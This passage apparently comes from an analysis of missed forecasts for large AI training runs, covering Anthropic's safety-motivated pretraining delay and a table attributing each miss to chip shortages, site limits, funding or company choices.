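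The timing fits this explanation poorly, because most of the measured acceleration came in 2026, after the growth trend, Aschenbrenner's growth rate and *AI 2027* had already missed their dates for a 10^27 run. In 2025 the more relevant advance was reinforcement learning for reasoning, which made post-training a cheaper way to improve a model. Algorithmic progress is therefore best treated as one of the reasons for companies' choices. The evidence for this is good for Anthropic, fairly good for OpenAI and weak for xAI, which used far more compute than its rivals without getting a clearly better model.

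### Anthropic's delay

A company can also postpone a run on purpose. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he says the main reasons are better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. ABC News reports that he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed far enough by January.

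Anthropic was not short of money, having raised $81 billion by selling shares eleven days earlier. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay, since the share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

Only Anthropic can say whether the hardware was ready. Late chips would have delayed the run in the same way, and the company could have used the time for safety work, but there is no sign that this happened. The delay is also one of several commitments, which makes the stated motive more believable. Lotz reports a trial 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model in research to improve its successors. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

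The delay caused none of the errors in the table. Every missed date for 10^27 FLOP had passed before November 2026, and even without the delay, a run of several months would not have produced a model by December. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a full stop as both infeasible and undesirable, so Amodei is not proposing a permanent limit on run size.

The postponement could not have been predicted from chip counts or company finances, and it could still affect an open forecast. Nesov guesses in his reply to backslashN that the postponed run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On hardware equal to 500,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent utilisation, that would take 88 days. With two months for testing, a mid-November start would have led to a release in mid-April 2027. A mid-January start leads to mid-June, about two weeks after the deadline for RAND's question. Unless Astra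 or another model resolves the question first, a two-month postponement could therefore turn a correct 81 per cent forecast into a miss. A postponement of exactly six weeks would leave the release just inside the deadline.

Rules could make such delays more common. Amodei also wants legislation to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until safety measures catch up. The date of the next record run would then depend partly on safety tests, as it would under the loss-based limits Kaplan discusses.

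### The likely cause of each miss

In the table, high confidence means the other explanations conflict with known facts, medium means they fit the facts less well, and low means at least two causes fit about equally well.

| Missed forecast | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 tournament's low costs | Participants expected money to be scarcer than it was | High |
| Suleyman's hundredfold Inflection model | Inflection had too little money for the chips | High |
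| Suleyman's thousandfold model | No site was large enough | High |
| Agent-1 in *AI 2027* | No site was large enough on the scenario's schedule | High |
| A hundredfold GPT-5 by August 2025 | OpenAI had too few chips | High |
| GPT-5 smaller than Manifold traders expected | OpenAI chose post-training and experiments | Medium |
| The trend's 10^26 run in March 2024 | Slow construction at first, then choice | Low |
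| Four forecasts of a 10^27 run in late 2025 | Companies used their chips for other work | Medium |
| Nesov's larger Anthropic model in 2025 | Choice, with better algorithms as a motive | Medium |
| Epoch's count of models above 10^26 | Smaller record runs and missing disclosures | Medium |
| Zuckerberg's tenfold Llama 4 | Choice, technical trouble or an unready cluster | Low |
| Musk's date for Grok 5 | Technical trouble or choice | Low |

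GPT-5 has two rows because the forecast errors had two different causes. OpenAI could not have trained a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute by the summer of 2025, even if it had wanted to. But it had already trained GPT-4.5, so it could have made GPT-5 as large as that.

The errors in the Metaculus cost forecasts for 2024 and 2025 need little explanation. The 2024 forecast was less than two months early, and the error in the 2025 forecast would disappear with a different assumed price per chip-hour. Uncertainty about prices also makes it impossible to tell whether Benaich's billion-dollar forecast missed by months or years.

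Four forecasts expected a 10^27 run in late 2025. Apart from companies choosing not to do one, the main possible explanation for the error is that a run failed or was kept secret. A shortage of money explains it poorly, since chip prices rose and lenders were willing. Slow construction explains the earliest missed dates better than the later ones. xAI could not have finished such a run before August 2025 even using all of Colossus 1, so the trend's September date depended partly on xAI starting as soon as its chips were ready. By December there had been time for a run and two months of testing.

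Llama 4 is harder to explain. Meta had the money, but it may not have connected enough H100s in time. It may also have chosen to keep Behemoth small, or run into trouble while training it. A record of how many chips Meta had linked in one cluster in late 2024, and what it used them for, would settle much of this.

It is still unclear whether xAI rented out chips because its training software wasn't ready or because it preferred the income to finishing Grok 5 sooner. Colossus 2 was training seven models at once in April, which suggests that chips were available for Grok 5 but is consistent with both explanations.
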